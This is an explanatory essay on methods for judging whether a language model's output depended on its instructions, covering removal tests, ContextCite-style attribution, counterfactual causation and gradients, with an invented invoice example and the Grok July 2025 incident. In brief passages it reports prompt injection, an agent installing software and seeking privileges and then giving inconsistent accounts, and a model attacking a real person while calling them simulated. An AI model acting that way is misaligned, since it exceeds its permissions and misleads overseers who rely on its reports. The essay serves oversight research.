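# What it means for a model output to depend on its instructions

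## What are we asking when we ask whether an output depended on its instructions?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text and assigns probabilities to the words that could come next. Companies build assistants on such models by giving the model standing instructions along with each user's request. An assistant that can use tools also takes in emails, web pages and files as it works. The people who oversee an assistant often want to know whether its instructions were the reason for an answer or action. Machine learning researchers have developed methods that score each part of an input by its contribution to an output, and such a set of scores is called an attribution. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed theories of when one event causes another. These approaches define dependence differently and can give different answers about the same output.

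### What the model reads, and who wrote it

A model's context is the text it has available when it produces an output. Several parties write this text. The operator, who deploys the model, writes the standing instructions, usually in an opening block called the system prompt. The user writes requests. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, groups most of the rest (documents, search results and tool outputs) as "conversational inputs". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for its models, assigns a role to each message. OpenAI writes the system messages, operators write the developer messages, and end users write the user messages. Assistant messages contain what the model wrote earlier, and tool messages contain the output of programs.

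Tool messages pile up because most assistants work in a loop. The model writes a command, for instance to open an inbox. A program executes it and appends the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer text. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the context at step t as

H(t) = (T, A(1), …, A(t−1), O(1), …, O(t−1))

where T is the user's task, the A's are the model's past actions and the O's are the observations those actions brought back. After ten or twenty steps, most of the context may be text that neither the operator nor the user wrote. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) sorts such a history into user text, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memory, and treats all of them as jointly determining the next action.

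Both companies give these parts unequal authority. Under OpenAI's rules, tool messages and quoted text have none by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. Anthropic gives the example of a user who shares an email containing instructions. Claude should not follow those instructions directly, but should take into account that the email contains them. Text is untrusted if it has no authority to instruct the model. People with authority can delegate some of it. For example, a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature implicitly allows it to follow the project's README file. Untrusted text may also have a more limited authorised influence, such as supplying a fact or an address the task needs.

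A text's authority concerns how the model ought to treat it, while its influence is the effect it actually has. A text's influence may not match its authority, because the model receives every part of the context as one long sequence. OpenAI warns operators that, without clear formatting, it can be "extremely difficult" for a model to distinguish malicious instructions in untrusted input from the operator's own. Attackers exploit this weakness through prompt injection, in which they plant commands in material that an assistant will read.

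Before asking what influenced an output, an overseer also has to establish what the context was, which can be difficult. According to OpenAI, operators may not know what its system messages contain and may not receive the model's hidden reasoning. Operators can also insert "assistant" messages that the model never produced. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software cuts part of it. An instruction that has been cut can affect later outputs only through its influence on the text that remains.

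### From context to output

Software first splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the output ends. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, separates each step into a deterministic computation of the probabilities and a random draw. A token with probability 0.01 should come up about 10,000 times in a million draws from the same context. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, and at temperature zero the same context gives the same output, at least approximately.

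Each token's probability depends on the context and on the tokens already drawn. The probability of a whole output y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, given a context x, is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole reply has probability 0.36. Long outputs have very low probabilities even when there is little doubt about what the assistant will do, because it could word the same message in thousands of ways. An overseer usually cares about the action and not the wording, so the relevant quantity is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that carry out that action. For example, "The assistant sends the invoice to finance" covers every output that calls the mail tool with that file and that address, regardless of the covering note. When nobody can compute the sum, an overseer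 can estimate it by running the model many times on the same context and counting how often the action occurs.

### What the input leaves out

The formula doesn't show the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, but the probabilities depend on them as well as on the context. A differently trained model would assign different probabilities given the same context. The tendencies that training produces, such as obeying system prompts or avoiding sending files to strangers, are the model's trained dispositions and are not part of the input.

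The same words can affect a model's output through training or as part of its input. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, says that it plays a crucial role in training and "directly shapes" Claude's behaviour, though the behaviour might not always reflect it. If an operator pasted the document into a system prompt, it would be input text, and somebody could delete it to see what changed. If the model has learned it through training, there is no passage to delete. Training can have a large effect. In research that Anthropic published in May 2026, training Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour to zero on a different kind of test, in which the model itself faced a dilemma while using tools.

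An output can depend fully on both the model's instructions and its dispositions, because an instruction affects only a model disposed to respond to it. An attribution over the input divides credit for the output among pieces of text and assigns none to training. If every piece of text receives a small score, the model's dispositions may explain the output, but establishing that requires comparing different models, or one model's behaviour in many contexts.

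### Changing one thing and leaving the rest

Records of past behaviour are a poor guide to dependence. A falling barometer precedes storms without causing them, since low air pressure produces both. Likewise, operators who write strict instructions may also connect their assistants to fewer tools, so comparing their logs with other operators' logs would not separate the effects of the two. An intervention avoids this problem by setting one part of the system to a chosen value and letting the rest respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the ideal as a "surgical" change, one that can affect the outcome only through the part that the experimenter changed. This is unusually easy to attempt with a language model, because an overseer can copy the context, delete one sentence and run the model again.

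The effect of an instruction is ill-defined until somebody specifies what replaces it. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes the same problem for a researcher who wants to know how a patient's gender affects a model's medical answers. The researcher could state the gender explicitly or swap the pronouns, and the model may react to the wording as well as to the gender. "The effect of gender" could therefore refer to more than one experiment, which leaves the intervention ill-defined.

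Interventions are a way to test counterfactual dependence. An output depends counterfactually on a part of the input if the output would have been different had that part been different. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973, starting from the thought that a cause is "something that makes a difference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two features of the theory that carry over to language models.

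One question is what to hold fixed. Suppose a supplier adds a request to an email only because the operator's published rules call for it. If the operator had never written the rules, the supplier might not have written the request either. Lewis's standard reading of counterfactuals normally keeps history as it was up to the moment of the change, without reasoning backward to how the change might have come about. The overseer therefore removes the instruction from the model's context and leaves the email as it arrived.

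The other concerns chance. In one example, a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter, and a dial controls how likely the bomb is to explode. Somebody turns the dial up and the bomb goes off. It might have gone off anyway, so it is false that the bomb would not have exploded if the dial had been left alone. Turning the dial was still a cause. Lewis's amended definition requires only that the chance of the effect would have been much lower without the cause. How much lower it must be remains an open question, which comes up constantly with sampled outputs.

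Nobody can go back to the original run and remove one sentence from the prompt. Beckers argues that running the model again on the altered prompt is still the right way to find out what it might have done, even when its outputs vary by chance. Other researchers have proposed also reusing the random draws from the original run.

### Why an overseer asks

Even with the definitions settled, the question "what did this action depend on?" can have more than one correct answer. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, describe an airline assistant that cancels a booking. The decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but the booking number in the command comes from the customer's request. An auditor checking compliance therefore needs the policy, while one checking the number needs the request.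 To test whether automated methods can distinguish such questions, they assembled 1,396 auditing queries, each with its own annotated source in the history. They distinguish the traces they look for, which lie in the visible history, from causes inside the acting model.

Overseers differ in their purposes as well as in the detail they want traced. Four questions need separating.

An overseer may ask whether an action should be allowed when the assistant has proposed it but not yet done it. AttriGuard, which He and colleagues built for this situation, checks each proposed tool call and tries to separate calls supported by the user's intent from calls driven by untrusted text. The verdict has to arrive before the tool runs, and a wrong one either lets an attack through or blocks legitimate work. An overseer can allow or forbid some actions from the rules alone, without knowing what prompted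 them.

We may also be asking why a particular incident happened. After the chatbot Grok produced offensive replies in July 2025, its developers removed and tested lines of its instructions to find the ones responsible, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). In other cases, the cause remains unclear. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an assistant that read ordinary technical material and then, against earlier guidance, installed software and sought extra privileges. The study leaves open whether the material caused the behaviour or merely coincided with it. Asking the assistant did not help much, because it first reported a technical failure and later, in a structured debrief, gave an account much closer to a breach of policy.

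We may be asking who or what is responsible for the output. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) lists ways an assistant can do harm that its operator didn't intend. The model may misread its goal or pursue it too far, the operator may have specified the task badly, or outside content may have redirected the assistant. The operator may still be responsible in any of these cases. Knowing what caused the output helps us judge who is responsible but doesn't settle the question, because responsibility also comes from commitments. Anthropic describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude, and operators who accept its usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms.

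We may be asking whether the model will follow other instructions later. A single output is little evidence about this disposition, because an assistant that did as its operator wished might have done the same under the opposite instruction. *Propensity Inference* (2026) therefore varies the system prompt, from mild encouragement to think for oneself up to an explicit ban on deception and sabotage, and examines how the changes affect behaviour. Investigating an incident can lead to the same question. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) deals with a security incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated. In follow-up tests, the investigators made it explicit that the person was real and that the model should not attack, but they still observed attacks. Wording the task more clearly may therefore not be enough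 to prevent a recurrence.

### Two texts and one invoice

A small example lets us compare the methods on the same facts. A company runs a mail assistant. In the system prompt, the operator instructs the assistant to send every invoice to the finance department (instruction O). A user asks the assistant to deal with the new mail. One email, from a supplier, has an invoice attached and includes a line asking the recipient to forward the invoice to finance (line E). The assistant sends the invoice to finance.

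Suppose an overseer has run the same model many times on four versions of this context. "Absent" means the overseer deleted that sentence and kept everything else, including the user's request and the attached invoice. The numbers are invented.

| Operator's instruction (O) | Line in the email (E) | Probability that the assistant sends the invoice to finance |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.05 |
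| present | absent | 0.90 |
| absent | present | 0.90 |
| present | present | 0.95 |

The last row shows what happened. The first row shows what the remaining context and the model's trained dispositions produce without either text. Only O came from a party entitled to give the assistant orders. Which of the two texts did the sending depend on?

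## What does it show if the output changes when the instruction is removed or rewritten?

The most direct way to test an instruction is to delete it, keep the rest of the context, and measure how the output's probability changes. The drop is the text's leave-one-out score:

score of text i = P(y | x) − P(y | x without text i)

In the invoice example, the assistant sends the invoice to finance with probability 0.05 if the context contains neither the operator's instruction nor the line in the email, 0.90 if it contains only one of them, and 0.95 if it contains both. Deleting one of them lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90, so each scores 0.05. Someone who saw only these two scores might wrongly conclude that the assistant would have sent the invoice to finance without either text.

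### Why two sufficient texts both score near zero

A leave-one-out score measures what a text adds when everything else is present. Here, either the operator's instruction or the email line is enough to get the assistant to send the invoice, so deleting only one has little effect. Deleting both lowers the probability of sending it by 0.90, nine times the sum of their separate scores.

Removal tests become less reliable when more copies can produce the same result. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which three AI agents give the same perfect answer. Any group with at least one of them earns 14 points, and an empty group earns none. Removing one agent leaves the total at 14, so each agent's measured contribution is zero. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and formal theories of causation have to address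 it separately.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) scores each part of a context by the information about the output that only that part supplies. The researchers think repeated text should score low, because they worry that crediting every copy makes one source look like several independent ones. Suppose one person tells you to turn left for the café and another repeats the advice. Sengupta and colleagues would want to credit the first person and give the second almost nothing. But they prove that their formula gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, so neither person would get credit. An attacker could exploit this by planting the same command in two emails.

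A large leave-one-out score is easier to interpret. It means the output would have been much less likely without the text, given everything else in the context. The text might still not have been enough to produce the output by itself.

### Choosing what to remove and what to score

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences around it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The model's answer to a question about San Francisco may then change, even though the sentence that mentions the city is still there.

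Researchers can avoid some of these side effects by blanking a text out instead of deleting it. In *ProxySPEX* (2025), Butler, Agarwal and colleagues replace the removed words with a placeholder. *Tokengeist* (2026) leaves the words in place but blocks the model's attention to them (attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens). This keeps all the later tokens in the same positions. A third option is to substitute a neutral sentence of similar length, which controls for the effect of having any extra sentence there. None of these methods is right in every case. If an instruction scores highly under deletion but not under neutral substitution, the high score may be an effect of the deletion itself, so the overseer should hesitate to draw a conclusion about the instruction.

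Removing part of a prompt can also change the output because the remaining prompt is incomplete. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a word problem that asks how many hours a girl and her mother need to finish a 360-piece puzzle if the girl places four pieces a minute and her mother two. The model answered 1 in all five samples. When the researchers deleted the puzzle's size and the girl's speed, the problem could no longer be calculated, and the model gave small, generic numbers of hours. Those answers reflected both the missing facts and how the model tends to handle a broken question. The effect of deleting the requirement to convert to hours is much easier to explain, because the problem was still coherent and the model usually answered 60, the number of minutes.

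The same thing can happen with a system prompt. If the operator's only instruction was to send invoices to finance, deleting it leaves the assistant with no operator instructions. The model may treat that as a different kind of situation, for instance by asking the user what to do with every message. The probability of sending the invoice to finance would then fall partly because the model has no operator instructions, and not only because it lacks the one about invoices.

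The overseer also has to choose which output to score. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce its original response word for word. This is convenient to compute, because it takes only one pass through the model, but it can mislead an overseer who cares about the action. Suppose the system prompt also tells the assistant to sign its messages "Accounts Team". Deleting that line would make the exact covering note very unlikely, so the line would get a high score, even though the invoice would still go to finance without it.

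Scoring only part of a response can also hide its dependence on an instruction or document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues imagine a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth year comes from a document, and the age follows from the birth year. If the researcher keeps the first sentence and scores only the age, the document appears not to matter. Similarly, an assistant might write "I'll forward this to finance" and then call the mail tool. If the overseer deletes the operator's instruction but keeps the assistant's announcement, the assistant will probably still call the tool. Tokengeist handles such chains by tracing an output to earlier text and then tracing that text in the same way.

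### Removing many texts at random

A complete set of leave-one-out scores takes one run of the model for every text, plus one for the full context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to need fewer runs and to capture what happens when several texts are missing at once. The method splits the context into sentences and keeps or deletes each one with probability one half. The model then computes how likely its original response would be given the sentences that remain. After repeating this with different random deletions, ContextCite fits a linear formula to the results:

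log(P / (1 − P)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it was missing, and the weight w₁ is that sentence's attribution score. The left-hand side, the logit, maps probabilities onto an unbounded scale, because a sum of weights could otherwise predict a probability above 1.

In one example, a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite uses only 32 random removals. Ordinary regression couldn't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses a fitting procedure called LASSO, which penalises non-zero weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This works when a response relies on few sentences. The number of removals needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number. Two sentences explained most of the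 Antarctic answer, and removing both had roughly the sum of their separate effects.

In the invoice example, random removal picks up more of each text's effect than leave-one-out does. Fitting the linear formula to the four rows of the earlier table, without the penalty, gives each text a weight of 2.94, compared with a leave-one-out score of 0.75 on the same logit scale. The weights are larger because half of the comparisons are made with the other text missing, when each text makes a large difference. But the formula fits badly, predicting probabilities of 0.14 with neither text, 0.75 with one and 0.98 with both, whereas the true values are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95. A sum of separate effects can't represent a case in which the second text adds almost nothing.

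Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this failure when many sources contain the same information. If an instruction appears five times, for instance, deleting one copy matters only when the other four are already gone, which happens in one of every 16 random removals, or about two in 32. The researchers suggest holding back a few removals to check whether the fitted formula predicts them, which would warn the overseer of the failure.

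ContextCite worked well when a single text had a strong effect. Attackers used planted commands, built by an optimisation procedure, to take control of Llama-3-8B in 91 test cases, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of them. It was less reliable when the planted text changed only a detail in an otherwise ordinary answer.

### What later methods add

Much of the later work reduces the computation required. In AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues reuse computations that different runs share, use a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one, and score whole paragraphs before scoring sentences within the highest-scoring ones. Together these shortcuts can reduce the computation needed for the scores by a factor of more than 300. The paragraph step assumes that the sentences' scores add up to roughly the effect of removing the paragraph. This was close to true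 in their question-answering data, but it would be false for the invoice if both texts were in the same paragraph, because their scores add up to 0.10 and the joint effect is 0.90. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains one formula that works across examples instead of fitting a new one for every response.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the leave-one-out values with a number of model evaluations that depends on the error they will accept, not on the length of the prompt. They treat removal as gradual, so that a token can be partly removed. They measure how the output changes when tokens are reduced slightly from the full prompt, including how the rate of change itself varies, and extrapolate to complete removal. Their guarantee assumes stability, roughly that the more complicated terms in this extrapolation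 shrink quickly. Measurements on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, were consistent with that assumption. They also prove that no method using the same kind of evaluations can do substantially better. Because the method estimates leave-one-out values, redundant instructions would still score as low as before.

Butler and colleagues changed the formula instead. ProxySPEX includes interactions, meaning terms for what happens when particular texts occur together. The invoice table fits such a formula exactly:

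P(send) = 0.05 + 0.85 × O + 0.85 × E − 0.80 × O × E

O and E are 1 when the text is present and 0 when it is absent. The negative last term expresses the redundancy, and a positive one would mean that the texts had more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Hundreds of texts have far too many combinations to test, so ProxySPEX relies on Butler and colleagues' observation that when a large group of words interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. Their method reproduced model outputs about 20 percent more faithfully than linear fits did, but it needs many more runs. At the largest setting they tested, a context of 100 sentences would take about 5,300 runs, compared with ContextCite's 32.

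An overseer with one suspicious action and a handful of candidate texts may not need any of these methods. Four texts can be kept or removed in 16 combinations, and running all of them shows every redundancy among those texts, though the difficult part is identifying the candidates.

### When training supplies the same thing as the text

A text can also be redundant with what the model learned in training, and no combination of deletions will reveal that. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a programming document with a sentence correctly stating that a command works in an older version of a software library. If the model learned this in training, deleting the sentence hardly changes the answer, so the sentence gets the same low score as an irrelevant one.

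Trinh and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions by training models on one collection of cybersecurity documents and keeping a second collection out of that training. They then asked 1,987 questions, each with a context that mixed three passages from each collection, and used four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, to identify which passages the model had already learned. The best result was 52 percent correct, where guessing would give 50. The methods weren't designed for this task, and the researchers had to add a rule for turning scores into labels, so the result doesn't count against the methods' ordinary use. But it does mean that we can't tell from a low score whether the model ignored a passage or didn't need it.

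Operators often tell assistants to be polite, to avoid giving out passwords or to refuse dangerous requests, which training has usually taught the model to do already. If deleting "never reveal a password" changes nothing, the assistant may be disregarding its operator, or it may already have been trained to do what the operator wants. The difference will matter when the operator gives an instruction that conflicts with the model's training.

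### The Grok incident

The best-known public use of removal tests is the search for the instructions behind Grok's offensive replies in July 2025. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the code that feeds Grok its instructions. By the next day, Grok was posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting from users. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

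xAI published a longer explanation at the end of that week. The update had been live for 16 hours and had unintentionally brought old instructions back into use. To find the words responsible, xAI's staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments", an ablation being a test in which one removes part of a system. They named three passages. One told Grok to tell it like it is and to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and avoid repeating what the original post had already said.

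xAI also described how these lines had done their damage. Grok had put being engaging ahead of its core values, and it had reinforced whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The company singled out the instruction about tone, which had led Grok to match earlier posts when it should have refused. It removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

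If the tests were sound, they support the claim that Grok was much more likely to produce such replies with those lines in its prompt than without them. That justified removing the lines. But the explanation doesn't give rates, numbers of runs, or the combinations the staff tried, so it is unclear whether any one line was enough or all three were needed. If two of the lines had each been enough, removing one at a time would not have stopped the replies, which would have wrongly suggested that neither line caused them.

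xAI drew a broader conclusion. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported, the company blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the underlying language model. Removing lines from a prompt can't establish this, because the model stays the same in every run. Testing the model's contribution would require giving the same lines and the same threads to other models. Some of them might have become blunt and chatty while still refusing to praise Hitler. If so, the hateful replies depended on both the prompt and Grok's training, and the disposition would still be there after xAI had deleted the lines. The users' posts were a further condition, since an instruction to reflect a post's tone does little harm in a friendly thread.

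The Decoder gave other reasons to look beyond the prompt. xAI had released little about Grok's training data or alignment methods, and Musk had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts". The newer Grok 4 model's reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts on contested subjects, and xAI said it intended to correct this in the model itself. These facts don't show that training caused the July replies, but they make the missing comparison between models more important.

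### Whether the output follows what the instruction says

Deleting the three passages stopped the antisemitic replies, so the replies depended on the passages being there. But none of the passages asked for antisemitism, and deleting them doesn't show how the replies were related to what the passages said. Testing the effect of an instruction's content, rather than just its presence, requires changing what it says and seeing whether the output changes to match.

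An output can change when an instruction is removed even if the model wasn't using the instruction's meaning. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompts for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some gave sensible instructions, some were irrelevant and some were misleading. Models learned the task from examples just as fast with many of the irrelevant and misleading prompts as with the good ones. This held for models with up to 175 billion parameters. Models trained specifically to follow instructions also often predicted well under bad prompts, even with no examples. A researcher who had compared a good prompt only with a blank one could have credited the prompt's meaning with an improvement that a misleading prompt would also have produced.

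Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran a sharper version of the test on newer models, the Qwen3.5 family, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They kept each question the same and reversed the instruction, asking for a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to a sum. Among the questions a model had answered correctly under the normal instruction, they counted how often it gave the same answer under the reversed one. On a reading-comprehension test, the smallest model repeated the correct answer 96 percent of the time and the largest 4 percent.

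If the smallest model had only been told to answer correctly, it would have appeared to follow the instruction, but it tended to answer correctly almost regardless of the instruction. Larger models mostly didn't have this problem, with some exceptions. On one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model went back to the ordinary answer 18 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the next largest. The test was also rather strict because the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so on the multiple-choice questions a model had to find the right answer and avoid it within a single token.

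In "Causation as Influence" (2000), David Lewis revised his 1973 theory to give a general account of this kind of dependence. He still considers what would happen if the cause were absent, but now also considers versions of it that happen a little differently or at another time. One event influences another if the effect varies across a substantial range of such alterations, not too far from what actually happened. Whether, when and how the effect occurs then depends on whether, when and how the cause does. An event causes another if a chain of influence connects them.

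Lewis discusses an example much like the invoice. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. If either officer had kept quiet, the soldiers would still have advanced, so removing one order doesn't show which one caused the advance. But soldiers obey the higher rank when orders conflict. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated, while a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. On Lewis's account, the soldiers advanced because of the major's order.

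An overseer can do the same with the two texts in the mail assistant's context by changing the department each one names. Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are again invented).

| Operator's instruction names | Line in the email names | Sends to finance | Sends to legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| finance | finance | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| legal | finance | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| finance | legal | 0.91 | 0.03 |
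| legal | legal | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The destination follows the operator's instruction. A different model could have followed the email instead and still had leave-one-out scores of 0.05 for both texts. The last row rules out another possibility, that the model sends invoices to finance whenever any text mentions forwarding them.

In the two middle rows the texts conflict, whereas in the original context they agreed. The swap therefore shows which text prevails when they disagree. Applying this result to the original run assumes that the model processes agreement and disagreement in the same way. But a model may have learned to favour the system prompt when it detects a conflict, and otherwise to act on whichever request came last.

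### Choosing the alterations

Lewis's definition doesn't specify which alterations count as "not too far" from the original, so we have to choose them. For an instruction, some alterations should change the meaning and others only the wording. If the output depends on the instruction's meaning, it should change when the meaning does and stay the same when the instruction is only paraphrased.

Models often comply differently when an instruction is reworded but its meaning stays the same. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compares different ways of telling a model to leave something out, such as direct negation, avoidance and exclusion. The patterns of compliance differ even though the requirement and the program that checks it stay the same. Farajidizaji and Raina also found large wording effects, mainly in middle-sized models. Their 9-billion-parameter model failed to reverse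 the sentiment of financial news 57 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across three wordings of the instruction. A test that used only one rewritten prompt could have suggested either that the model follows the instruction or that it ignores it almost completely.

Adding text can also change the output regardless of what the text says. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) examines robot-control models that take an image and a written task. After a failed attempt, the researchers added a sentence correcting how the robot should move. As a control, they reran the failures with a neutral sentence of similar length that asked the robot to follow the task as written and make sure to succeed. In some models, the neutral sentence turned more failures into successes than the corrections did. Models with extra training on detailed instructions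 did move in the directions the corrections specified, but their success rate didn't consistently improve. An overseer who measured only success would have missed that their movements depended on the content of the corrections.

Researchers who look inside the model still need to choose good test cases. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the internal activity of 17 open models with and without various system prompts. Prompts that assigned a persona noticeably changed about half of a model's layers, while safety prompts changed about 7 percent. A prompt telling the model it had no restrictions produced almost the same layer-by-layer profile as the restrictive safety prompts, with a correlation of 0.997. They conclude that the two kinds of instruction engage nearly identical pathways and that models register safety prompts without deeply acting on them.

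The measurements support a weaker conclusion. The profile records how much each layer changed but not in which direction, so two opposite instructions could move a model equally far in opposite directions. The 100 test queries were also general, covering facts, reasoning and creative writing. Changing a safety instruction should make little difference to how a model handles harmless queries, whether the model follows the instruction or ignores it. To distinguish these two cases, the test would need requests that the restrictive prompt forbids and the permissive one allows.

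## What do gradients and relevance propagation measure?

Removal tests need a separate run of the model for each text or combination of texts. Gradients and relevance propagation score every token in about one extra pass through the network, which helps when a context runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Both methods require access to the network's internal calculations, so a model's developer can use them, but an operator who only sends prompts and receives text usually can't.

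A gradient describes how the output would respond to a very small change, and relevance propagation divides up an output score that the model has already produced. Neither method deletes anything, so their scores can differ from the results of a removal test even when all are computed correctly.

### Changing a token slightly

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. These numbers can vary continuously, so we can calculate how fast an output score would change if one of them changed slightly. This rate is the gradient. The output score is usually a logit, the raw score the model gives a possible next token before it converts these scores into probabilities.

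Each token has one gradient for every number in its embedding, and researchers have to combine these into a single score. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe two common ways of doing so. If the embedding is x₁, x₂, … and the gradients are g₁, g₂, …, the scores are:

gradient score = |g₁| + |g₂| + …

gradient-times-input = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …

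Suppose a token's embedding has only two numbers, 2 and −1, with gradients of 0.5 and 3. The gradient score is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, and gradient-times-input is 1 − 3 = −2. The gradient score means that the output is sensitive to this token, but it doesn't show whether the token made the output more or less likely. The negative gradient-times-input score suggests that the token made the output less likely. An overseer can score a whole instruction by adding up the scores of its tokens, but longer instructions tend to have larger gradient totals because gradient scores are never negative.

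Gradient-times-input estimates how far the output score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the rate of change stayed constant. An embedding of zeros doesn't correspond to any word, so this differs from deleting the token. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the gradient by the difference between the network's values on the actual prompt and on a contrasting prompt. For the invoice, the contrasting prompt could name the legal department instead of finance. The calculation would then estimate the effect of the instruction's content, which deletion alone can't isolate.

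An overseer has a similar choice about which output to explain. Arras and colleagues study subject-verb agreement and explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. An overseer could likewise explain the logit of "finance" minus the logit of "legal". Text that made the assistant more likely to name either department, without favoring one, would then get a score near zero.

### Why an important text can have a small gradient

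The formula for the invoice example was

f(o, e) = 0.05 + 0.85o + 0.85e − 0.80oe

where o stands for the operator's instruction and e for the line in the email. To take gradients, we treat o and e as dials that can sit anywhere between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The gradient for o is 0.85 − 0.80e. With both texts present it is 0.05, and the gradient for e is also 0.05. With both absent, each gradient is 0.85. The first text to arrive makes a large difference, and by the time both have arrived there is little left to gain. Researchers call this saturation.

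Here the gradients equal the leave-one-out scores because the formula is linear in o when e is fixed. Gradients therefore have the same problem with redundant texts as removal tests. They can also be small for a text that has no backup, a problem that removal tests don't have. Suppose the email line is missing and the operator's instruction alone raises the log-odds of sending the invoice from −3 to 5. The probability then rises from 0.05 to 0.99, so the leave-one-out score is about 0.95. But the gradient of the probability, with the instruction fully present, is only about 0.05, because probability changes little with log-odds when it is already close to 1.

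Explaining a logit instead of a probability avoids this flattening, but others occur inside the network. Attention weights, for example, come from softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. When one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change in the scores barely changes the weights, although a large change might shift the model's attention to another text. Arora and colleagues tested a method called GIM, whose developers blame this saturation for much of the failure of gradients in language models. GIM uses a softer version of softmax to compute the gradients but doesn't change the model's output.

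Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) similarly show in *XAI for Transformers* that gradients in a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, describe its behaviour only locally and so don't reliably identify what each input contributed. They trace the problem mainly to attention and to normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network.

A large gradient on an instruction shows that the output is sensitive to it at that point. A small gradient could mean that the model ignored the instruction, that other text made it redundant, or that its effect had already saturated.

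### Gradients on instruction words

This affects how we should read studies of instruction following. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used gradient attribution to measure how much outputs depend on the instruction words in a prompt. They were studying instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a text-continuing model to respond to requests.

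A measure like this can detect changes in which parts of the prompt a model is sensitive to. If the instruction words carry a larger share of the total after tuning, the output has become more sensitive to them relative to the rest of the prompt. This is useful evidence about what training has changed, and it can be gathered from ordinary prompts without constructing altered versions.

Comparing raw gradient sizes is riskier because the gradient of a probability P contains the factor P(1 − P). If tuning raises the probability of a response from 0.90 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.09 to about 0.01. The gradients with respect to the instruction would then shrink about ninefold even if the underlying logit were as sensitive to the instruction as before, so a model that had become better at following the instruction could appear to depend on it less.

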